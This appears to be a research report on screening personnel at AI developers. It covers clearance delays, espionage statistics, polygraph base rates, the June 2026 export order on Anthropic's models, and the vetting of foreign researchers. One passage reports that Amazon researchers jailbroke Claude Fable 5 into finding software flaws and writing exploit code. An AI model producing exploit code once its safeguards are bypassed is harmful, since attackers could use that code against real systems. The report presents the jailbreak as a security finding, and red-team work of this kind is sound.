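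Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much faster. When a vetted person moves to another organisation at the same or a lower level, the new organisation can accept the earlier decision, which officials call a transfer of trust. Within the Defense Department this takes up to two days. Other agencies are generally supposed to accept each other's decisions too, but GAO has reported problems with this for years. A cleared engineer who joins an AI developer with no classified work cannot transfer the clearance, but the developer still benefits indirectly because investigators have already examined the person once.

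Government agencies and defence contractors want the same people. In September 2026, CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Continuous vetting allowed DCSA to stop offering nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, which should leave more time for new applicants. But the automated checks also produce alerts that need review, and some of these require an investigation. The number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz.

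About 984,000 contractor employees are now in the system. According to ClearanceJobs, their employers complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract, and that nobody can tell them how long it will take to resolve. The averages for new clearances do not include these delays. A private company that sets up its own continuous vetting would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

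DCSA also hopes to save time with AI. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, who leads analytics and innovation there, said AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). He described tools that make many small decisions and assemble the evidence for a senior analyst, who reaches the final conclusion. He did not name the systems or give results from completed cases.

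The idea is plausible for tasks such as comparing records or summarising a file. It would save less time when investigators are waiting for a former employer to reply or a reference to agree to an interview. Adjudication is now the longest stage for contractors, so they would probably benefit most from a tool that prepared files for adjudicators.

### The delayed computer system

Much of the planned improvement depends on a computer system called the National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had breached its personnel office and stolen vetting files and other sensitive data on more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began work on NBIS as a replacement system in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and later targets, and in early 2024 DCSA paused the project to rethink it.

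The department now plans to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them all. It aims to finish development by the end of September 2027 and retire the old equipment in the following fiscal year. It had spent $2.4 billion by September 2024, about $1.1 billion of it on developing NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

Czyz told Congress that the new cost estimate was reliable but the schedule was not. DCSA had not identified the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish date. Without one, managers can't easily tell which delays will hold up the whole system. Programme officials objected that a fixed path would misrepresent how they work, because they develop software in small steps and revise their plans as they go. That is a reasonable way to write software, but other agencies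 have to plan around the finish date, and they have little reason to trust it because at least 46% of the project's milestones slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

Overbaugh, who became acting director after the Pentagon dismissed DCSA's leaders, told Congress that earlier assurances had been "too rosy" and that the recent progress was fragile. In May 2026 the Pentagon appointed a permanent director, Joseph Tonon, who has worked in defence policy and for private cloud companies.

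The inventory fell to its record low even though NBIS was unfinished. The delay to NBIS has probably had more effect on the later reforms, because officials need the system for wider automated adjudication, fuller continuous vetting and better data on waiting times. They planned to complete Trusted Workforce 2.0 by the end of fiscal 2026 and now expect to finish two years later. A developer planning its security for 2027 should therefore assume that waiting times will be close to current ones.

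### Vetting in the United Kingdom

Britain has had similar delays. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a central service in the Cabinet Office, handles most of the country's national security vetting. A National Audit Office investigation published in January 2023 found that the service was missing its targets and had built up a backlog in Developed Vetting, the most intensive of the main levels. The service reports mainly the share of cases it completes within a target time, which is hard to compare with American averages. British applicants also need a sponsor, and a company cannot buy clearances for staff whose work does not require them.

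The two countries differ most clearly in how they treat foreign nationals. Britain generally expects applicants to have lived there long enough for investigators to have a record to check, usually five years for Security Check, the level for regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting. Non-citizens who meet this requirement can qualify for some posts, although the government reserves many of the most sensitive ones for British nationals.

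A rule based on residence would suit AI developers better than one based on citizenship, because many of their researchers come from abroad. It would also have made Alfozan eligible for an investigation, since his reported 15 years in the United States are more than Britain normally expects even for Developed Vetting. But a residence rule would still exclude a researcher who arrived last year, however trustworthy, because investigators would have few local records to examine.

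## What clearances miss: convicted spies and the polygraph study

The government rarely learns which rejected applicants would have become spies, so it is hard to judge how much protection contractors gain from the 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance. It knows much more about the people it cleared who became spies. The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been betraying secrets for 20 years, and the centre has studied such cases ever since.

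### How many spies held clearances

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed PERSEREC's records of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most were convicted, and the others include people who defected or died before trial. When they began offending, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of those with a clearance, 95 were cleared to Top Secret or higher.

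Some of the 62 had once been cleared. Ten passed on classified information they remembered after losing access to it, and two had kept documents to sell. Another 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. The uncleared share rose from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began in 1990 or later. This is partly because the later group includes more people accused of offences that need not involve classified information, such as breaking export laws or acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

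Access to secrets normally requires a clearance, so most people who steal secrets will have one, however good the vetting is. These numbers therefore don't show that clearances usually fail. The US has about four million clearance holders, according to Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent (Kelly and Shlegeris, fireside chat *Control & Computer Security*). Only 37 of Herbig's cleared offenders began spying in 1990 or later, which is fewer than two a year. Others have certainly gone uncaught, but known spies are a tiny fraction of the people who passed vetting.

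### When they decided to steal, and why

A narrower PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material, all arrested after November 1985. Many of them are probably in Herbig's group too, so the two totals can't be added. For 74 of the 83, the researchers found no evidence that the person had chosen the job or career to steal.

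The study does not report how many of the 74 were cleared, but at least 44 were. Fifty-three of the 83 held a clearance when they began, and at most nine of those were suspected infiltrators. The rest showed no sign of having planned the theft when they took the job. The study relied on public sources such as press reports and court records, which may have missed some well-hidden plans, so the true number of cleared people who had not planned the theft could be lower than 44.

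PERSEREC's parent agency, DHRA, gives the same explanation in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for why so many damaging spies held high clearances. There may have been no reason to refuse them at the start, but people change, sometimes years later. The more recent case of Nathan Laatsch fits this account. He joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance and worked with the division that looks for insider threats (US Department of Justice, *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*). In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to trying to share secrets with a foreign government, and he was allegedly angry at the Trump administration (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*).

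Money was the strongest motive for 102 of Herbig's 209 offenders. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, were the strongest motive for 52, and resentment, usually about how an employer had treated them, for 27. Coercion was the strongest motive for only five, all of whom began before 1980. Among those who began in 1990 or later, money was the strongest motive for 25 and divided loyalties for 24. The researchers inferred motives from public accounts, some of which rely on what spies said about themselves after their arrest, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

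Jaros and colleagues found that money was the most common motive, but only 21 of the 83 had shown the kind of behaviour that adjudicators look for under the financial guideline. They concluded that greed was a more likely explanation than financial pressure. A credit check would have found nothing alarming about many of these people.

Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst with a Top Secret clearance, was thinking about leaving government for a well-paid consulting job when he met Tai-Shen Kuo in 2006. Kuo promised him a part in a new defence business in Taiwan, took him to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. Bergersen passed him secret information about arms sales, believing it was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was working for China. A clearance investigation a few years before the two men met could not have revealed their relationship.

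### What vetting showed about three famous spies

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, on and off, for more than two decades. The FBI never gave him a polygraph, so it is unknown whether one would have caught him. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, had kept his clearance after a reinvestigation in 2011. Officials later judged that investigation inadequate, partly because it had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation.

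Ames's case is evidence about the accuracy of a test, while Hanssen's employer skipped a check and Snowden's investigators did one badly. More thorough work might have helped with Hanssen and Snowden, although even a complete investigation of Snowden might have found no reason to expect a leak.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph to the background investigation. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then judges whether the person is lying. The most thorough assessment of polygraph security screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which focused particularly on staff at the Energy Department's laboratories.

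The council imagined giving the same test to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The examiners must also decide how suspicious a result has to be to count as a fail. The table shows the results at two such thresholds.

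| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the strict setting, the agency has to find eight spies among 1,606 people under suspicion. At the lenient setting, it has only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies have passed and can carry on spying. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

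The council thought even these results were too optimistic. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening involves vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and the council expected polygraphs to be less accurate there. It called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" (National Research Council).

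### How to work out the share of true positives

A true positive is a spy who fails the test, and a false positive is an innocent person who fails it. To find what share of the failures are true positives, one needs three numbers:

- the base rate, *p*, which is the share of spies among everyone tested
- the detection rate, *s*, which is the share of spies who fail
- the false alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of innocent people who fail

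In the council's example *p* is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.001. At the strict setting *s* is 0.8, and *f* is 1,598 out of 9,990, or about 0.16. Multiplying the ten spies by 0.8 gives eight true positives. Multiplying the 9,990 innocent people by 0.16 gives about 1,598 false positives. Eight divided by 1,606 is 0.5%, so about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The same calculation for a group of any size is:

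share of true positives = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

At the lenient setting the answer is 2 out of 41, or about 5%.

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely as an innocent person to fail the strict test (80% versus 16%), so failing raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. The same failed test is much stronger evidence of guilt when the base rate is higher. In a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, the odds start at 1 to 1, and failing raises them to 5 to 1, an 83% chance of guilt.

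Nobody knows the real base rate of spies, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If 100 of the 10,000 employees were spies instead of ten, 95% of the people who failed the strict test would still be innocent. A much better test would help, but it would have to clear almost every innocent employee. If it caught eight of the ten spies and wrongly failed only eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, half of the people who failed would still be innocent.

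The same arithmetic applies to a small group at an AI developer. Suppose one of the 200 engineers who can reach a company's model weights is working for a foreign state. A check with the strict polygraph's error rates would probably flag that person, but it would also flag about 32 innocent colleagues. Suspending all 33 would remove about a sixth of the team. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but a personality test or software alert that made as many mistakes would create the same problem.

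One answer is to investigate people who fail a polygraph instead of punishing them. Doctors often follow a cheap, imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. It recommended that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failure only as a reason to look further. This worked with Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and he was arrested about a year later.

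Combining several kinds of check could also help, provided they don't all make mistakes about the same people. If a second check had the same error rates as the strict polygraph but unrelated mistakes, about 262 people would fail both, including six of the ten spies. That is a much shorter list, but nearly 98% of the people on it would still be innocent. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks but found no serious research on how well this works.

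The Energy Department had expected to cover more than 20,000 employees, but the number fell to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007 after it began requiring specific reasons for a test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing people because of a particular incident makes sense given the council's figures, since the base rate is higher among suspects. But the department also kept random counterintelligence tests, which lack this advantage.

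### What convictions can't measure

Vetting can be justified even if it is poor at picking out spies. About 98% of clearance decisions are favourable, so the government would refuse about 200 of 10,000 applicants. If ten of the applicants were spies and all ten were refused, about 95% of the people refused would still not be spies. Most refusals concern ordinary problems, such as dishonesty on the form or unexplained debts, and an employer may reasonably want to keep people with those problems away from its secrets even if they would never spy.

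Vetting may also discourage people from applying, including good candidates who fear failing a test despite having done nothing wrong. The National Research Council thought that even an inaccurate polygraph could deter violations and prompt confessions if people believed it worked. It also warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions.

There is some evidence that foreign agents try to get in through hiring. DCSA (2026) found that résumé submissions made up 28% of the suspected foreign attempts to collect information that companies with clearances reported, more than any other method. Some of these applicants may have been innocent, and the figure covers only attempts that someone noticed. Even so, an employer with no checks would probably be taking a real risk.

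Like the OpenAI and Google cases, conviction records can't show how many planted agents vetting keeps out. Most of the 83 thieves seem to have joined without a plan to steal, but that could be because vetting stopped planted agents, because foreign services rarely sent them, or because nobody caught them.

Nobody can directly measure what share of potential spies vetting catches without testing employees, which would be difficult. The US government tests airport screening by sending staff through with hidden weapons and counting how many the screeners find. Kelly said it would be highly unusual to test a randomly chosen employee in a similar way, by offering to buy secrets and seeing whether they agreed. Investigators normally need reasonable suspicion first, partly to avoid tempting someone into a crime they would never have committed.

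### What continuous vetting has found since

Most known spies seem to have turned after they were hired, so continuous vetting ought to help, but it is unclear how many spies it finds because published figures mainly count alerts and follow-up investigations. At the spring 2025 rate, about 400,000 alerts a year need review. Suppose there are about 14 new cleared spies a year, ten times as many as the PERSEREC records suggest, and each sets off one alert. About one alert in 28,000 would concern a spy. The other alerts could still help find people with serious debts or criminal charges, but reviewers would have little chance of recognising the spy from the alert alone.

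Many spies might not set off an alert. Of the 83 people whom Jaros and colleagues studied, 25 had shown behaviour that matched the guideline on criminal conduct, and 21 had shown behaviour that matched the guideline on finances. Even if no one matched both, 37 people matched neither, and some of the others may have had problems that never reached a court or a credit agency.

Other people were a more promising source of warnings. Twenty-one of the 83 had told someone outside the plot what they were doing. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. A tip also led the FBI to begin investigating Laatsch in March 2025. In 20 cases a setback at work, such as a demotion, had contributed to the decision to steal. The researchers recommended training staff to recognise warning signs and teaching managers to handle discipline without creating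 a grudge, neither of which requires waiting for a clearance.

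## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Herbig's 209 offenders were all Americans, and the US government normally clears only citizens. AI developers also depend on researchers from other countries. Export law can require a company to get a government licence before showing certain technology to a foreign employee, even one working in its California office. In June 2026 the government used this law to bar every foreign person from two new Anthropic models, and it withdrew the order 18 days later.

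### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company to obtain a licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, noted that the order covered foreign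 nationals on the company's own staff. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order's immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models could do the same. The administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited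 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The Washington Post reported that officials had already been considering export controls for weeks, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company suspected of ties to China (relayed by SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*). These reported concerns were all about outside users. Foreign employees lost access because the order applied to every foreign person, not because anyone had accused them of anything.

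On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again without a licence. It gave the same permission to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not the version made for the public. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

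By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. None of its published commitments mentioned staff vetting.

### The earlier proposal and later decisions

Administration officials had previously suggested barring foreign employees at all US AI companies from frontier models. The Information reported this in June, and industry opposition kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). After Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world, according to a summary of The Information's reporting in The State of AI's *The AI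 Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he planned to send similar letters to other developers, and whether he would use the normal public process if he meant the control to apply generally (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

In November the government removed a different control, an export classification for AI model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had created the classification in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, formally rescinded that rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's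 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rescission also removed the classification for weights. The June letter did not rely on that classification, so removing it probably would not stop Commerce from sending another letter like it.

### Deemed exports and whose nationality counts

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with possible military uses. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. For example, a company that lets an Indian engineer on a temporary visa read controlled source code in San Francisco needs a licence if sending the code to India would require one.

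Permanent residents such as Alfozan, protected refugees and asylees are not foreign persons under this law. If the Indian engineer becomes a permanent resident, the company can show them the same code without a licence. Anthropic described the June order as covering "any foreign national", which ordinarily includes permanent residents, but the first letter used the narrower legal term.

Defence contractors and chip makers have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades. In the June letter, however, Commerce treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce also counted remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export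 if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power.

The answer to this legal question determines how many foreign employees need licences. If only the weights are controlled, a developer needs licences for the few foreign employees who handle the files, but if access is controlled too, it needs one for every foreign researcher who uses the model.

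Commerce often tells companies by private letter that particular exports need a licence, typically chip sales to named Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, but applied the restriction to every foreign person in the world. He also relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

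### When a model's answer is controlled

Even without an order like the one in June, a foreign employee can receive controlled technology by asking a model for it. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. That definition applies whether the information comes from a blueprint or a chatbot. Just Security therefore argues that some outputs of frontier models are controlled even when the model is not, and that a developer has to judge case by case which outputs are controlled.

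Suppose a foreign engineer is testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The engineer asks how to build export-controlled equipment, and the model gives a working design. The developer may have made a deemed export. Tests for dangerous abilities carry more of this risk than ordinary work because they are meant to draw out such answers. Internal models add to the risk because they are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions.

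The developer can't always predict what the model will produce or which set of rules will apply to the output. Information about weapons and other military equipment comes under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the government's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that developers may have to exclude Chinese employees from some weapons-related tests, but not from the models in general.

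### What a licence involves

The civilian rules are more flexible. Some exceptions let a company release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so a developer would have to apply for a licence for each of them.

Each application covers one person, so a developer that wanted to give 40 Chinese researchers access to controlled material would need 40. Each includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up with someone else. They can approve an application on condition that the company follows particular safeguards.

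It is unclear how long approval would take for work on a frontier model. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria and timetable he would use. Until approval comes, the employee must stay away from the controlled work, whereas someone waiting for a security clearance can often get interim access. A developer could give the employee other projects, but that helps little if it hired them for the controlled work.

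### Technology control plans

Companies usually manage these risks with a technology control plan, which sets out written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that every frontier developer have a plan if its foreign employees might come across controlled information.

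Management commitment means someone senior is responsible for the plan and can enforce it. At an AI developer, that person would need the authority to delay a weapons-related test until suitable staff were available. A delay could be unpopular in the weeks before a launch, when developers usually have to finish such tests.

A factory might keep foreign visitors away from its production line. An AI developer has less on its premises to hide, but people can still read screens and overhear meetings. It could run its most sensitive tests and discuss the results in a separate room with a badge lock.

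Information security needs the biggest changes. A conventional company can record who opened each controlled file, because it knows which files are controlled. A model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends logging what employees ask internal models and the answers they get. These logs could discourage misuse and help the company find violations. They would also give it an accurate record if it decided to report one to the government.

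Logging on this scale is feasible, since Anthropic already required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. But the company would find a violation in the logs only after the employee had seen the answer. To prevent violations, a developer would also need filters or limits on who can use each model. The logs would contain any controlled answers, so the company would have to restrict who reads them. Logging would also do little about an employee who copied the weights and ran the model on a private machine.

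The company screens personnel by identifying which employees are foreign persons and checking names against government lists. It would look more closely at people who test models for dangerous abilities, and most closely at those who can move model weights or switch off safeguards.

Training would teach staff how to recognise an answer that might be controlled and what to do next. An engineer who gets an unexpectedly detailed weapons answer should stop and tell the compliance team, rather than paste the answer into a group chat for colleagues' opinions.

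To evaluate itself, the company checks whether its rules work. It could try to open a restricted test from the account of an employee who shouldn't have access, or compare a sample of logs with the conditions on each licence. It should also look for people who have changed teams but kept their old permissions.

A good control plan would have helped Anthropic only a little in June. The company could have used it to identify within minutes which employees to cut off, but not to keep them working, because the order required a licence for every foreign person regardless of safeguards. Control plans are designed for when most work is unrestricted and a small part needs protection.

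### How many researchers are foreign persons

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. The share who count as foreign persons under export law must be lower, because that category excludes citizens and permanent residents. Many people born abroad have become one or the other, and some Americans studied abroad.

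Just Security also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo. The tracker found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. These figures don't show citizenship either, but they suggest that strict treatment of Chinese nationals would affect many people. AI companies don't publish their own figures, so outsiders can't tell how many employees a ban would cover.

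### Whether to exclude foreign staff

Vetting is poor at identifying spies, which is a reason to consider a blunter rule such as a ban based on nationality. A company that cannot tell which engineer works for a foreign service can still reduce the number of people that service could easily pressure, such as those whose parents live under its control. A ban is also quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge an employee's character. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a developer might accept serious drawbacks to prevent even one theft.

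However, legal status is only a rough guide to this kind of pressure. A Canadian on a work visa with no ties to China is a foreign person, but a permanent resident with close family in Beijing is not. The ban would also not have stopped any of the American spies Herbig studied.

The other drawback is lost talent. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the June order became general policy, it could make frontier AI development unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models. Just Security considers China the main alternative destination for these researchers. Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming, and has approached leading researchers who have no connection to China. Forcing out a researcher who remembers a company's best training methods could also give a rival the information the order was supposed to protect.

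The size of this loss is uncertain. The figures on education and birthplace show that American AI depends on people from abroad, but they don't show how many of those people would leave if they lost access to the best models, or where they would go. Some might take other jobs in the United States or move to Europe or Canada. The June order was too brief to settle the question.

Whether a ban on foreign persons is justified probably depends on how much work it covers. If a developer had to keep them out of only the few jobs with direct access to weights, it would lose some good engineers, but most of its foreign researchers could carry on as before. Barring them from frontier models altogether would stop many of them from doing their jobs. Just Security opposes the broad ban but accepts that some people may have to stay out of particular weapons tests. The case for exclusion is much stronger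 for narrow roles like these.

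## Screening researchers whose records are abroad

A developer that keeps foreign nationals out of a few sensitive roles still has to decide how far to trust those it employs in other roles. Most records of their earlier lives are abroad, and an American company has trouble checking them. The Energy Department and the Pentagon employ or fund many foreign researchers and can draw on more help than a company can, but the Pentagon has still struggled to do its checks.

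### Gaps in foreign records

A criminal records check normally covers only the country that runs it. Northern Ireland's checking service cannot access other countries' records, so employers have to ask the applicant's embassy, according to *AccessNI criminal records checks*. A witness from Britain's police records office told IICSA, a public inquiry into child sexual abuse, that this limit made the British system "ineffective" overall for foreign nationals.

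Most countries issue criminal record certificates to their citizens and foreign residents, according to the British government's *Criminal record certificate requirement*, but an employer may not be able to request one. Gambia, for example, accepts no applications from third parties, according to another official guide, *Countries G to P*. The safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight notes that some countries have no checking system and that war can make records inaccessible. In exceptional cases, Britain's aviation regulator accepts evidence that no certificate is available, together with a sworn oath and a character reference (CAA, *Overseas criminal record checks*), though a foreign agent could easily supply the oath and the reference.

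Credit and employment records have similar gaps. A recent arrival with large debts in their home country may have a clean American credit report. A former employer abroad may have closed, or privacy law may stop it from answering. References are also harder to verify, because the person who replies may not be the professor the applicant named. The developer can reduce this risk by looking up the professor's contact details itself.

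The problem is worse when the government the developer is worried about also keeps the records. An intelligence service placing an agent could arrange a clean police certificate or a false job history. A government could also invent a criminal record for a dissident. A police certificate from such a country is reasonable evidence about ordinary crime but weak evidence about espionage.

The US government can partly get around this by asking its own intelligence agencies what they know about an applicant. A private company cannot search their files, so it could hire someone the FBI already suspects.

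### Workers with false identities

None of these checks works if the applicant uses someone else's name. North Korean operatives who get IT jobs at American companies typically apply for remote work, often under the names of real Americans. An accomplice in the United States may receive the company's laptop and keep it online so the worker appears to be in the country. The wages help fund the North Korean government.

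A background check on such a worker can be accurate but describe the person whose name they are using. The fraud also gets around any special rules for foreign staff, because the applicant is American on paper. A developer therefore has to check identity first, even for applicants who say they are citizens. It could ask every new employee to bring their passport to an office, where staff would check that they are the person who was interviewed and hand them their laptop instead of posting it. This takes about a day and would stop many of these schemes.

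### One researcher, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to hire a Chinese citizen, whom we'll call Dr Lin, to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. She earned her doctorate in Beijing on a state scholarship that ended four years ago, and has since worked at a university in California. Her parents and brother live in China.

Her passport and visa would show that she is the person both governments know as Lin. Her university could confirm her degree and its dates, and her supervisor could describe her thesis, but none of this would show what else she did in those years.

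Her publications are probably the best evidence of her career. They have dates, affiliations and co-authors in several countries, which would be hard to fake over eight years. The developer's own researchers could question her about the work, and an impostor would struggle to answer. The papers might also show that she had worked with a military laboratory. But a paper with 30 authors can link her to people she has never met, and her publications provide no information about unpublished projects.

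A researcher's papers usually name the grants that funded them, so the developer could compare those grants with the funding she declared. It could also ask for her scholarship contract, which might oblige her to return home or report to officials. The contract wouldn't reveal an informal request made later.

A search of Chinese company registers could find a firm that a researcher owned or directed, like the one Linwei Ding founded while he worked at Google. The AI developer would need more than the researcher's name, because many people may share it. The search would probably miss shares that a relative held for the researcher.

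Sanctions lists are quicker to check. The Pentagon's rules for university research draw on 13 US lists, most of which anyone can search online. These lists mainly name organisations, so the developer should also look up the researcher's university, funders and past employers. A clean result would mean only that the US government hadn't listed those organisations.

The developer would mostly rely on the researcher's own account of her travel. Passport stamps could confirm some trips, but not whom she met. An interviewer could ask about her relatives' jobs, offers of work in China and any approaches from officials. If she said that her brother works for a provincial government, the developer would have little means of telling whether she had left anyone else out. If it later found that she had lied in writing, it would at least have grounds to remove her access.

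Most of these steps take hours, although replies from abroad could take weeks. By the end, the developer could be fairly confident that Lin had the research career she described. It would still not know whether anyone had asked her for secrets, or what she would do if someone did.

### The substantive-contacts test

The developer then needs a way to weigh what it has found. One model comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, the US rules on military technology. It covers foreign companies that lawfully receive this technology and employ people from other countries, such as a British manufacturer with an Iranian engineer. Earlier rules had effectively forced these companies to collect their employees' nationalities and birthplaces, which could conflict with local privacy and human rights laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).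 Since 2011 a company has been able to screen its staff for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries instead. The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists what counts:

- regular travel to a restricted country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from there
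- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- anything else suggesting a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology could reach someone without permission to have it

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must also have employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and keep its screening records for five years.

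Lin phones her parents every week and visits them each year, so on a literal reading she would fail. The State Department's guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), is less strict and tells companies to judge the substance of each contact, such as what a relative does for a living or whether a business is a front. Under that guidance, her brother's government job would need a closer look, but her calls home probably wouldn't count for much. A job of her own with the Chinese government would generally have disqualified her.

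The guidance includes a sample questionnaire with 17 questions, which relies heavily on employees answering honestly. One question asks whether any tie to another country would make the employee break the rules, and a spy would be unlikely to say yes. The questions about salaries, homes and official posts are more useful because the company can check some of the answers.

The exemption in section 126.18 covers only foreign companies, so an American developer cannot use it to avoid getting an export licence for its own foreign employees. The developer can still use the section's screening questions in its own vetting.

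### Matching checks to access

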